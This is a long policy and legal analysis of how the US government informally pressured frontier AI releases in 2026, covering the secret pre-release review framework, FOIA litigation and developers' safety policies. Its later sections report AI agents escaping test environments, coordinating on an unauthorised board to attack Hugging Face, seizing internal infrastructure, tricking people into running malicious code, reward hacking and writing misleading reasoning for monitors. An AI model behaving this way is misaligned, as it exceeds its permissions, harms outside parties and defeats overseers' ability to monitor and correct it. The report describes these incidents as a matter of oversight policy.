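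A rough calculation shows how this can be true. Suppose a developer cares only about lost time. Let *D* be the delay if it complies, *p* the chance that refusing leads to a compulsory order, and *L* the time the order would keep the model off the market. Complying loses less time on average whenever *D* < *p* × *L*. Altman hoped for a delay of about two weeks. If he expected an order to last ten weeks, waiting was the better choice as long as the chance of an order was above one in five.

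Fable 5 came back after about 19 days. If OpenAI had known this in advance and considered only lost time, a two-week delay would have made sense only if the chance of an order was nearly three in four. But on 26 June, Fable had been offline for two weeks with no date for its return. An order could also do other damage, because it could arrive after customers had started to rely on the model, lock out OpenAI's foreign staff and carry criminal penalties. A fairly small chance of that could outweigh a two-week delay.

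OpenAI had one recent case to judge the chance by. Lutnick had written to Anthropic the same day Amodei resisted a voluntary withdrawal, and the models went offline despite the letter's weak legal basis. Harvard Law Review mentions sanctions law as another tool the government might have tried.

Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, compared the threat of export controls to a "Sword of Damocles" over every lab. Officials do not have to mention such a threat for it to work. Reddy, in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, makes the same point about the June order's voluntary review: "the incentives do the coercing". Reddy also considers the possibility that a developer could decline, betting that the government would not escalate. OpenAI had some grounds for that bet, since a second directive would have been embarrassing so soon after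 an order against licensing and the company could have afforded to fight it in court, but it would have been risking its main product.

The calculation leaves out other motives. OpenAI may have shared some of the officials' worries, and it had good reasons to stay friendly with the government. PYMNTS's *White House Signals Hands-On Approach to Oversight of AI Systems* describes an OpenAI proposal to give the government a 5% stake, worth about $42.6 billion, though Altman said reports of such an offer contained many inaccuracies.

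### The law on informal pressure

American courts have mostly dealt with informal pressure in cases about free speech. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission had sent book distributors lists of titles it thought unfit for young people. The commission could not ban books, but its notices reminded distributors that it could recommend prosecution, and police officers visited to ask what they had done about the lists. One distributor stopped selling the books, and the publishers sued. The Supreme Court ruled for the publishers, holding that it did not matter that the distributor was legally free to ignore the notices, because people do not lightly disregard officials' "thinly veiled threats" to prosecute them.

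*NRA v. Vullo* (2024) concerned Maria Vullo, New York's financial regulator, who had urged banks and insurers to reconsider their links with the National Rifle Association, a gun-rights group. The association alleged that she had also privately offered to go easier on one insurer's unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The Supreme Court held unanimously that an official may not coerce a private company to punish or suppress someone else's speech. It ruled that the association's allegations, if true, would amount to a First Amendment violation, but it did not decide whether they were true. Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* presents the ruling as a finding that New York had acted improperly.

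Officials may still try to persuade. To tell persuasion from coercion, courts look at the official's wording and tone, the official's power over the recipient, whether the recipient understood the message as a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences. For GPT-5.6, power is the easiest factor to show, at least for Lutnick, who had used his against a competitor 12 days before the call. The other factors are harder to show, since no account of the call includes a threat from him to impose export controls on OpenAI, and OpenAI describes the arrangement as voluntary.

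A challenger would also have to show that the pressure was aimed at speech. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a law blog, discusses a lawsuit in which the plaintiff asked a court to order OpenAI to cut off a user accused of stalking. OpenAI could choose to close the account, but the blog argues that a court order to do so would raise a free-speech problem because people use ChatGPT to create speech. By that reasoning, keeping a model from almost everyone affects a great deal of speech. The government would answer that it was worried about hacking and did not care what anyone wrote with the model. That is a good answer unless evidence of another motive turns up. The speech cases would protect a developer much more clearly if officials made a release depend on a model's output about the president.

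Somebody would also have to sue, and OpenAI had little reason to with a general release two weeks away. Customers shut out of the preview could have tried. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court held that social-media users could not sue because they had not shown that government pressure caused the platforms to remove their posts. OpenAI's customers would have found this easier to show, because the company publicly said why it was restricting access. But the restriction would probably have ended before a court could rule. A challenge under ordinary administrative law would have been even harder, because a court can usually review only an agency's final decision, and the White House says it didn't make one.

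### Whether this was licensing

Three days after the limited launch, Lee (2026) concluded in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* that the government was setting a policy for the whole industry rather than singling out Anthropic. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, also called the arrangement an "informal" licensing regime, and Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab had already spoken of a "backdoor" one.

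The approval of a new drug, Hassett's comparison in May, is a real licence and makes a useful test of the label.

| | Approval of a new drug | Release of GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | A statute forbids sale without approval | Officials cited none, and the June order disclaims licensing |
| Criteria | Published standards for safety and effectiveness | None published |
| Deadline | 180 days by statute, though the two sides often extend it | None; OpenAI hoped for about two weeks |
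| Written decision | An approval, or a letter listing the faults | None published; the White House denies giving permission |
| Appeal | A hearing at the agency, then a federal court | None |

The release of GPT-5.6 fails all five tests, so legally it was nothing like a licence. Most people who call it a licence know this and object to it for that reason. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) says that "nobody knows what the requirements are to get licensed", including the administration. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* describes the June order itself as part of a wider habit of governing by broad executive discretion.

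The words "de facto" still fit this episode, because OpenAI waited for an approval that no law required and announced the general release once it believed it had one. It is less clear that a system already existed, because by early July the government had intervened with two companies in quite different ways. Iwry's complaint that officials were "repurposing existing legal authorities" describes what they did to Anthropic, but they used no legal authority on OpenAI.

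The release also did not follow the June order, under which review comes before trusted partners get a model. The partners were already using the GPT-5.6 models while officials decided when everyone else could. Quartz (2026) also notes that a government-curated access list went beyond the order's voluntary review.

Defenders of the administration can argue that the episode was minor. DW reports that officials asked for a delay and "the company agreed". The delay lasted 13 days, and the public then got all three models. OpenAI also gave its own reason for going slowly, writing in the launch post that it had chosen "a phased release" partly because benchmarks could not capture every way people might use the model. The extra time also let testers find jailbreaks before the public could.

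Most of this is true, and it makes the episode much less serious than the withdrawal of Fable. OpenAI's agreement is the weakest part of the reply, because the company would probably have agreed whether or not it thought the request was reasonable. The short delay is a stronger point. A statutory review modeled on drug approval could have held GPT-5.6 back for months, so a developer might well prefer a few phone calls. But a written procedure could also be fast, giving officials the same 13 days and requiring them to tell the developer what to fix.

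## August to December 2026: a review framework the public cannot read

The June order gave the agencies 60 days to design the voluntary review. On 3 August, two days after the deadline, a White House official told reporters that the framework "was complete by the deadline". The official would not say what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Four months later, the White House has not published the framework.

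The order classified the cyber benchmark and its threshold, but not the framework. The official did not claim the framework was classified, but said the White House would not necessarily "broadcast" unclassified material to everyone.

### The reported contents

Most of the public information about the framework comes from anonymous sources familiar with a White House briefing for AI companies on 4 August. Axios published the most detailed account. A few more facts come from an index of withheld records that the government produced in October during a lawsuit. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the index. The only official text is the June order, which set out what the framework should cover.

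| Subject | What has come out | Kind of source |
|---|---|---|
| Completion | Finished by the deadline of 1 August | Official statement |
| Title and length | "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", seven pages, dated 31 July | Lawsuit records |
| Models covered | Closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks | Unnamed sources |
| Open-weight models | Outside the review, with no restriction after release | Unnamed sources |
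| Length of government access | Up to 30 days | The June order; unnamed sources also mention a 30-day review |
| Security during the review | High-security storage and detailed logs of who uses the model | Unnamed sources |
| Staff | Limits on employees' access during the review | Unnamed sources |
| When to submit | As close to public release as possible | Unnamed sources, describing advice at the briefing |
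| Reviewers | Officials from various parts of the administration, with no single office in charge | Unnamed sources |
| Trusted partners | Emails and a letter to developers naming cleared partners, from 25 June to 17 September; names withheld | Lawsuit records |

According to Axios' sources, the framework doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk", though both terms need definitions. A model can be the best in the world at launch and fall behind a month later, and a model that is average overall may be the best at finding software flaws. The 2023 White House commitments had a similar problem with the phrase "more powerful than the current industry frontier", which let companies argue that a particular release wasn't covered.

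"National security risks" also seems broader than the order, which covers only cyber capabilities. The phrase might include a model that could help build a biological weapon. Perhaps the classified threshold settles such cases and the definition is only a general description. If so, a developer can't tell from the framework alone whether its model qualifies, and has to ask.

The Daily Signal (2026), a conservative news site, reports that some people in the industry felt the briefing gave them little guidance. Others said this was because the framework was a work in progress that would change with the technology. The framework is only seven pages long, so it probably doesn't go into much detail.

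The reported timing is also hard to reconcile with the order, which sets its 30 days before trusted partners get a model rather than before public release. Axios' sources described a "pre-release" review and advice to submit models close to public release. A developer that followed this advice would have to skip the partner stage, delay its launch to include one, or give partners the model before the government had finished its review. OpenAI did something close to the last of these with GPT-5.6 in June. The framework may specify which option officials want, but the public accounts do not.

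### Why open-weight models are outside the review

Axios' sources said the framework explicitly states that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after their release. The next day, the Daily Signal reported that officials had told companies the framework might later include open-weight models. In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an article for the legal site Lawfare, still listed which models the framework covers among the unknowns.

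The exclusion is odd on safety grounds, because testing before release matters most for models that can't be withdrawn afterward. Transformer's *A secret AI framework won't work* says the exempted models arguably pose the greatest risks.

There are also reasons to leave open-weight models out of the review. The best ones trail the best closed models by less than a year, so officials reviewing closed models will usually find a dangerous ability in those first. Many of the strongest open-weight models also come from Chinese developers, who are unlikely to hand them to the NSA. A voluntary American review of open-weight models would therefore mostly add work for the American companies that compete with those developers. The first argument gets weaker as the gap closes, and it would not apply to an open-weight model that was the first to reach a dangerous ability.

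Lobbying may also have played a part. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, a leading American developer of open-weight models, met Trump, Bessent and Lutnick in the week before the briefing. Nvidia staff also took part in the briefings, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). There is no published account of Huang asking for the exemption. Stan (2026) notes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that officials largely left other open-source developers out of the preview, so those developers have to rely on press reports to learn that the review does not apply to them.

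### The objection about internal use

The most specific criticism of the reported contents concerns models that a company's own staff use before launch. Transformer attributes it to John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI.

Suppose a company has an early version of a model that already writes code well, and a later version with better safeguards. Once it submits the later version for review, its staff cannot use that version for up to 30 days, so they keep using the early one. The company could avoid some of this disruption by submitting the model as late as possible, as officials reportedly recommended. But then its staff may have used the model for months before anyone in government saw it. In both cases the rules reward a company for running less safe versions internally and for showing the government only the finished product.

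In July, OpenAI models escaped an internal test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A review of a nearly finished model shortly before launch would have come too late to prevent this. According to an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, cited in Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), about 1,200 AI agents had coordinated on an unauthorised message board, and some 700 of them took part in the attack. Hugging Face counted 17,600 hacking actions over five days.

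Republicans in Congress raised the same gap. On 5 August, Senator Jim Banks of Indiana wrote to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about what he called the "undisclosed models loophole", a phrase from a report by the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank (Office of Senator Banks, *Sen. Banks Recommends Oversight of Unreleased AI Models*, 2026). Banks pointed out that OpenAI did not realise its own agent was responsible until several days after Hugging Face had detected the break-in. He also cited Anthropic's disclosure that its models, including an internal research model, had got into the systems of three outside organisations. He argued that testing before public release is enough for most products, but that an AI model can do harm before its developer releases it.

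Part of Schulman's objection depends on an ambiguous Axios report that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the review. Axios did not say whose employees, and Transformer took this to mean the developer's staff. But the June order told the agencies to guard against insider risks while the government has a company's model, and limiting which officials could use it would serve that purpose. Such a limit would also fit with the secure storage and access logs, which look like protections for the developer's property. If the limit applies only to government employees, developers' staff lose no access when a model is submitted early, and half of the objection no longer applies.

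The advice to submit late would still be a problem. Late testing helps officials decide on public release because they can test the version the public will get, but it reveals little about the risks of internal use. An agency that wanted to assess both would need to test a model at least twice. The White House does not appear to have answered this objection publicly.

### How the disclosure dispute developed

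Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reviewed a draft of the framework in late July and sent in edits, according to Politico's reporting in Fortune (2026). The order had told the agencies to design the review with developers, but this meant that the companies under review could comment on the rules while Congress and outside experts could not.

On 3 August, the day of the announcement, five Democratic senators (Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Christopher Coons and Mark Kelly) wrote to six senior officials, including Bessent and Lutnick (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). The senators accepted that the administration may have had real security concerns in June, but argued that "even justifiable interventions can create broader harm" when the standards are opaque. They asked nine questions and requested an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary.

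Several of the questions were about things missing from the Anthropic and OpenAI episodes. The senators asked which officials decide, how a company can present technical evidence or appeal, and how the government distinguishes an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable danger. They also asked what legal authority officials rely on when they informally tell a developer to change a model, especially if they mention export controls as the alternative, and how officials record such demands. The undisclosed changes to GPT-5.6 may have resulted from a demand of this kind.

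The White House briefed selected companies the next day. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, names OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft among them. Officials told the companies that the framework would stay private. According to Semafor, the officials also said they would hold a public event later that month to promote it. Semafor also reports that people in the industry worried that companies outside the meeting might not volunteer for a review they knew so little about.

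Protect Democracy, a non-profit group that campaigns against authoritarian government, then sought records under the Freedom of Information Act, which requires federal agencies to release records to anyone who requests them unless an exemption applies. On 7 August the group wrote to the Treasury, the Office of Science and Technology Policy, the export-control bureau and the national cyber director's office, asking for the framework's text, the companies taking part, the terms and the legal authority. It also asked about Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws that the White House had set up in July under another part of the June order. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation made a separate request, arguing that "final agency decisions like this are textbook public records".

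Protect Democracy wanted quick answers because developers release new models every few weeks or months, and each release may bring new decisions about access. The cyber director's office replied on 17 August that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. The export-control bureau and the Treasury did not reply within the 10 days the law allows for deciding whether to speed up a request. On 1 September the group sued all four agencies in the federal court in Washington.

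Outside the courts, 28 organisations also pressed Trump to publish the framework, in a 9 September letter from Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). They ranged from the Center for American Progress to Americans for Prosperity, a free-market group that usually opposes regulation. They argued that secret rules would make it harder for Congress to write a law and would disadvantage smaller developers. A day later, CBS News reported that the White House had still not released the text.

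In a joint report to the court on 15 September, Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four kinds of record: the framework's text, documents naming the trusted partners, terms Gold Eagle had given to AI companies, and records of the legal authority for both programmes. But on 30 October the government refused to release anything, despite what The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* describes as an agreement between the two sides.

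### What the index of withheld records shows

With its refusal, the government supplied an index that lists each withheld document and the legal grounds for withholding it. It covers 30 records with a total of 60 pages:

- the seven-page framework, dated 31 July;
- a seven-page draft of an executive order on AI security, dated 24 May;
- 28 emails and letters to AI developers, 46 pages in all, naming the trusted partners with clearance to use a covered model before release.

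The index does not reveal the contents of the messages to developers, but it shows that they ran from 25 June to 17 September. They began the day before OpenAI's limited launch of GPT-5.6 and five weeks before the framework existed. Officials had therefore been clearing named customers before they had written any rules for doing so, and they continued afterwards. The government says the names come from confidential customer lists that developers gave the cyber director's office. This supports OpenAI's account of June, in which the company proposed partners and the government responded. It is harder to reconcile with a White House official's statement in July that the scope of a release rested "entirely with the companies".

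The draft order is the only record the government cites for its legal authority. It dates from three days after Trump called off the first signing, and it apparently includes a discussion between the cyber director's office and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. A draft order cannot give an agency any power, though the discussion may well identify statutes that do. But if the search was thorough, the four agencies have no later document explaining the framework's legal basis.

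The government claims three exemptions for the framework itself. One protects national security, and in its letter the government warns of "grave damage" from disclosure. This exemption applies only to properly classified information, but an official had publicly discussed the framework as unclassified. Perhaps part of the document is classified, someone classified it later, or the official spoke imprecisely.

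Another exemption protects internal deliberation and legal advice. It usually covers the drafts and arguments that precede a decision, but the White House had announced that this document was complete and had gone through it with outside companies. The government also relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects information that companies share about cyber threats. The act could plausibly cover parts of a customer list, but it seems a poor fit for a procedure the government wrote.

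The letter also claims that no part of any record can be separated out and released. This is a strong claim, since the press had already reported the document's main provisions. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on any of these grounds by 6 November, so the government may still have to release some of the text or explain its position in more detail.

### Secret tests and secret procedures

There are much better reasons to keep the framework's tests secret than to keep its procedure secret, but much of the argument over secrecy doesn't distinguish between the two.

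If the benchmark's tasks became public, they could end up in a model's training data, and a high score would then show only that the model had seen the answers. A developer could also train a model to score just below the threshold. The tasks may draw on classified knowledge about foreign hackers or about weaknesses in American networks, and publishing them would show attackers where to look. Protect Democracy accepted these reasons for secrecy and did not ask for the benchmark or the threshold.

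But an attacker learns very little from knowing the procedure, such as which office a developer should write to, how long officials have to answer, or how a company can challenge a designation. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute told the Daily Signal that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but "no good reason to hide how the program works". The coalition of 28 groups similarly accepted some deletions but insisted that the standards and structure be made public.

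According to the Daily Signal, defenders of the secrecy cited national security and the fact that the document was still changing. National security could justify removing some details of the procedure, such as where the government stores models and how it protects them. It might also justify withholding the partners' names, since a thief could target the least secure organisation on the list. But Anthropic had published the names of its main Mythos partners in April, so keeping such names secret can't be essential in every case.

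The other defence, that the framework is still changing, is weaker because agencies can publish rules that change as long as they date each version. Developers do this with their own safety frameworks, and under the Seoul commitments they have to announce changes and give reasons. Keeping a document private until it stops changing would mean never publishing it, because the models it covers will keep improving.

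Secrecy about the procedure also makes favouritism harder to detect. The Center for American Progress imagines a president holding back one company's model while clearing the model of a rival in which his family had invested. It offers no evidence that this has happened. But a company that suspected officials had treated a competitor better would have no written rule to cite, and a court would struggle to judge whether officials had followed their own process.

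### The reported order to stop publishing test results

The government has also become more secretive about what its testers find. In a letter of 26 June, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, raised reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its findings on frontier models (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He cited a Wall Street Journal article of 9 June about the White House reining in the center, and asked Cairncross and Kratsios to let it keep publishing where possible. His letter is not independent evidence that anyone gave such an instruction.

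Budd praised the NSA's cybersecurity expertise and wanted the agency to work with CAISI. But he argued that publishing findings helps other researchers and shows American businesses which products to avoid. On 1 May, CAISI had published an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, and its earlier work had exposed security flaws in DeepSeek's models. A general ban would also stop reports like these, which served the administration's policy towards China.

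OpenAI's safety report for GPT-5.6 had no section on CAISI's tests, although the GPT-5.5 report did. This is consistent with such an instruction, but OpenAI may have had other reasons.

Publishing detailed results on an unreleased model could help attackers decide which model to steal or which safeguards to probe. The American and British institutes addressed this risk in 2024 by publishing their findings on Claude 3.5 Sonnet only after its release. If the testers had published even summary scores for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 in the same way, outsiders could compare the two models and more easily judge whether the government had good reason to force one offline and hold the other back for 13 days.

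### A public accord alongside the private framework

The administration has been more open about a separate agreement. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" in late September, after a meeting with Trump. They agreed to a four-point plan that includes independent audits and "robust internal controls". The agreement is voluntary, like the framework, but it includes Nvidia, whose open-weight models the framework leaves out.

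On 3 December, company leaders and the chairs of the administration's AI task force agreed to set deadlines for four central goals of a non-binding accord, apparently the one mentioned earlier. One goal is to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). If these auditors can examine models that only a company's staff are using, they could cover some of the period that a review shortly before launch would miss. It is unclear whether they will share their findings with the officials who run that review.

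## July to December 2026: how developers changed their release policies

Google and OpenAI gave American officials an early look at new models in the weeks after the June interventions, and Anthropic had promised to do so when Fable 5 came back online. The other changes developers made before the end of the year had much less to do with the interventions. Developers had started to restrict access to their best hacking models before June, and they gave other reasons for most of the later changes, usually that AI agents had broken out of test environments over the summer.

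### Anthropic's framework after the directive

Anthropic issued five versions of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, between late February and early July 2026. Four came before the export-control directive. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, a week after Fable 5 returned, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December.

The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists five changes in version 3.4, most of which concern the Risk Reports that the company publishes every three to six months. Anthropic must now give the full text to at least 200 employees, instead of all staff with regular clearance. It must disclose when it has cut something from the public version. A report can describe the company's models as they stood up to 30 days earlier, and several outside reviewers can each check a part of it.

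The remaining change concerns a threshold for AI that automates AI research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic also counts it as crossed if AI progress doubles in speed, with two years' progress in one, or if the company expects this to happen, provided that automation is plausibly a large part of the reason. For example, if a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms three times as efficient, the combined gain is ninefold (3 × 3), and a year at double speed would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Version 3.4 makes clear that the overall pace has to rise. If the yearly gain would have fallen from ninefold to fourfold without AI's help, and AI kept it at ninefold, AI's contribution would be large, but Anthropic would not treat the threshold as crossed.

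None of the five changes concerns government testing or notifying officials. The policy also omits the commitments Anthropic had made to the government about a week earlier, and it does not say that the US government is supposed to see some models before the public does. It mentions export controls only as a possible reason for redacting a report. Anthropic may well be keeping the commitments anyway, since it covers legal duties that go beyond the policy in separate documents and could do the same with promises to officials.

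The policy also has no threshold for cyberattacks. Its four thresholds cover two levels of help with chemical and biological weapons, AI systems that could sabotage the work people trust them with, and automated research. Yet the June order's review measures only cyber abilities, and officials acted against Fable 5 because of them. Anthropic held back Mythos and put strict classifiers on Fable 5, which shows it took the danger seriously, but it did so outside the policy that is supposed to tie test results to safeguards. The policy therefore could not have settled the 12 June argument between Amodei and Bessent about whether the bypass was serious.

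Version 3.4 requires Anthropic to delay a model that crosses the automation threshold in two situations. If Anthropic has a clear lead, it must wait until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. If all its competitors with such models have strong safety measures, it must wait until its own are at least as good. Neither requirement covers a close race against a careless rival, where a promise to wait would put Anthropic at the greatest disadvantage. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the promise to pause that Anthropic dropped in February did cover this situation. In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks appropriate. The policy sets no conditions for withdrawing a model that is already on sale, and Anthropic did not add any after the withdrawal in June.

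### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks

OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May, five days before Trump signed the June order. OpenAI (2026) presented it as an explanation of how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU code of practice. Legislation therefore prompted the change, rather than the White House's plans. The framework applies to models the company has released and, in some cases, to models that only its staff use, where the risk is that a model might get around human oversight.

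OpenAI's main rules remained in the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025). The framework tracks three areas of dangerous capability and, unlike Anthropic's policy, counts cyberattacks among them. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was preparing another version, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol had not reached the "Critical" level in July. OpenAI linked the rewrite to an unreleased model that had got into outside systems during an internal test. Officials had raised a different concern about GPT-5.6, which was that customers might misuse it.

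All three developers decide for themselves when to use outside testing. Under the clauses quoted in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic and Google DeepMind use external evaluations "as appropriate", and OpenAI works with third parties "when available and feasible". Companies had used much the same wording at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit. None of these clauses names a government body or guarantees testers a minimum amount of time.

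Anthropic has firmer rules for outside review of its Risk Reports. It must get a review when a report covers a model that crosses the automation threshold and the public version leaves out too much for readers to judge the conclusions. The reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic. They see an almost complete text, and the company asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. They can criticize Anthropic publicly as long as they don't reveal confidential information. But Anthropic does not publish a Risk Report with each new model, so a launch does not have to wait for the reviewers.

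### What officials see before a launch

Developers have publicly attributed only a few changes to the government. OpenAI said it limited the first release of GPT-5.6 because officials asked it to. Anthropic promised early access when it brought Fable 5 back. Google said on 21 July that it had made its 3.5 Flash Cyber model available to the government before release, according to Fortune (2026). In early August, OpenAI previewed Astra, its next family of models, to policymakers and regulators in Washington, as Transformer reports.

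These contacts with governments differ a good deal in kind, and so does the evidence for them.

| Model | Contact before general release | Who described it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 (OpenAI, July) | American and British government testers examined it | OpenAI and press reports |
| 3.5 Flash Cyber (Google, July) | The US government had access | Google |
| Astra (OpenAI, August) | Policymakers and regulators in Washington saw a preview | Press reports |
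| Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic, September) | UK AISI did not take part in the testing | Press reports |
| OpenAI's newest model in September | UK AISI tested it | British government |

A preview for policymakers may be only a demonstration. Officials learn what is coming and have a chance to object, but they can't find a jailbreak without access to the model.

Developers were already giving officials notice before June. OpenAI had begun to show them GPT-5.6 before the directive against Anthropic, and CAISI had been testing unreleased models since 2024. The directive made it much riskier to skip this step, while an early briefing takes little effort and may spare a company a surprise like Anthropic's. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026), which summarises reporting by Politico, says the industry wanted a formal process but was wary of pressing the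 White House for one in case it got export controls instead. An adviser who works with the large developers said they seemed to be "walking on eggshells". Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026) concluded in July that companies had to keep the government happy while everyone remembered what had happened to Fable.

Anthropic also hired its first chief global affairs officer, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, in early August. Transformer expected him to mediate the company's strained relationship with the administration. The hire looks like a response to the events of the spring and summer, although Anthropic might have created the post anyway because it was about to go public.

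The interventions held up releases only briefly. Saif Khan, a former technology adviser in the Biden administration, said in late June that they had produced "an almost complete moratorium on new releases". Both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 were publicly available within two weeks of his comment.

### Selective access before and after June

Staged release is harder to credit to the government, because Anthropic and OpenAI had both adopted a form of it by the time officials intervened. Axios' *AI+* (2026) described the practice on 10 June, two days before the directive. OpenAI was vetting security researchers and organisations and giving those it trusted a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer guardrails to look for software flaws and study malicious code. Anthropic was working on a formal programme to decide who could use Mythos 5 and later models with fewer restrictions. Organisations had spent two months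 lobbying the company for access to the first Mythos.

When a user asked Fable 5, the public version of Anthropic's model, about a high-risk subject in cybersecurity or biology, the system passed the question to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic expected the system to pass on some questions about legitimate security work too.

Both companies had commercial as well as safety reasons for these arrangements. Vetted access lets a developer sell a dangerous ability to customers who will pay well for it, without offering it to everyone. It also gives the developer considerable power over the security industry, because firms without access have to compete with firms that have it. The developers had set up this selection process themselves before the White House became involved in June by commenting on customer lists.

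Some developers outside the government's review have also adopted staged releases. In early August, the AI company Thinking Machines published a staged release plan for open-weight models, which it described as a safe path to publishing them. The government's framework reportedly excludes such models, so satisfying its reviewers is unlikely to be the main reason for the plan.

Anthropic also loosened some of its restrictions. By early August it had cut Fable 5's refusals of biology questions by around 85%, while still blocking questions that could serve both research and weapons. Officials were more concerned about cybersecurity, and the classifier Anthropic added after its dispute with the government had made Fable 5 stricter about coding. These changes are what one would expect if the company was tuning each safeguard separately.

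### Pauses after the summer's agent incidents

In August, OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. It also tightened network access, permissions and the isolation of test environments across its research systems. eWeek reports that it made these changes after the attack on Hugging Face, which it also connected with the rewrite of its framework. Several weeks before the attack, OpenAI had found that agents had taken over some of its internal infrastructure, but according to Transformer it kept training and testing the models. By August its attitude had evidently changed, more likely because of the damage to another company than because of the White House's interest in GPT-5.6, which had ended with the model's general release a month earlier.

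OpenAI's new monitoring tools are meant to alert its safety and security teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and to pause the model automatically if nobody resolves the alert in that time (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic built a system that scans a model's actions as it works, blocks anything that looks like an attempt to escape, and ends the task (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic also blocked most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters by default and moved about 150 product engineers to security work. It had started moving the engineers in April, when it announced Mythos, two months before the directive.

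In October Anthropic also finished building an automated system for finding jailbreaks in its biological-weapons classifiers. The company had set this goal in February, with a deadline of January 2027, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. It therefore planned the system before the government complained about Fable 5, although it finished the work afterward.

Outside testing contributed to some of the incidents. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 broke into another company during a cybersecurity test, reportedly because the outside evaluator, Irregular, had set up the test environment incorrectly. Irregular had also tested GPT-5.6. During a UK AISI evaluation with internet access, Claude Mythos 5 tried to trick real people into approving and running malicious code in real open-source software. The institute urged caution in interpreting the episode, but said it had not expected such behaviour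 to go so far. More testing before release therefore also means that capable models run more often in environments that may be badly configured.

On 30 November Amodei announced another delay in an essay that also proposed legislation. Anthropic was holding back the training of its latest model by at least six weeks to improve its security and its alignment, meaning how closely the model's behaviour matches what people intend (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Amodei said that no particular incident had led to the decision and that Anthropic wanted to hold itself to a higher standard.

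Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, describes the same essay as announcing a pause in the general release of new advanced models. That would differ from a delay in training, because a company can postpone training its next model and still release the ones it has finished. Ortutay's account fits a statement Anthropic made six days before the essay, which mentioned delays to a recent model's pre-training, the long first stage of training. Either way, the delay was a real setback for a company that had listed its shares only eleven days before.

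Companies' stated reasons are not conclusive. A developer may prefer to attribute a delay to its own high standards rather than to a concession to officials, and companies wary of offending officials had good reason not to complain in public. Officials may also have pressed for some of these changes privately, as they did with GPT-5.6. But the August pause and the new monitoring concerned the agents' behaviour inside the companies, whereas the known government demands in June concerned what outsiders could do with a released model.

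### The debate over keeping models internal

By late November many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed that their companies could safely release their strongest models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen people familiar with the internal discussions. They said both companies had models far more powerful than those on sale and were struggling to control them in tests.

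The employees' concerns are partly technical. In reinforcement learning, more capable models are also better at cheating to earn rewards, including by getting around safety rules. Researchers have relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch this. According to Mills's sources, the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write misleading reasoning for the people checking it. If they are right, pre-release tests would be least reliable for the most advanced models, which need testing most.

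People inside the companies disagreed about what to do. Some thought the problem could be solved, others wanted to keep future frontier models for internal use, and some wanted to stop training new ones. Keeping a model internal prevents customers from misusing it and competitors from copying it by asking it questions. But the company's own agents can still do harm with it, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face, and outsiders have less chance to find its faults. It also gives one company sole use of a very capable model. For example, an unreleased version of Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem that had been open for more than 150 years.

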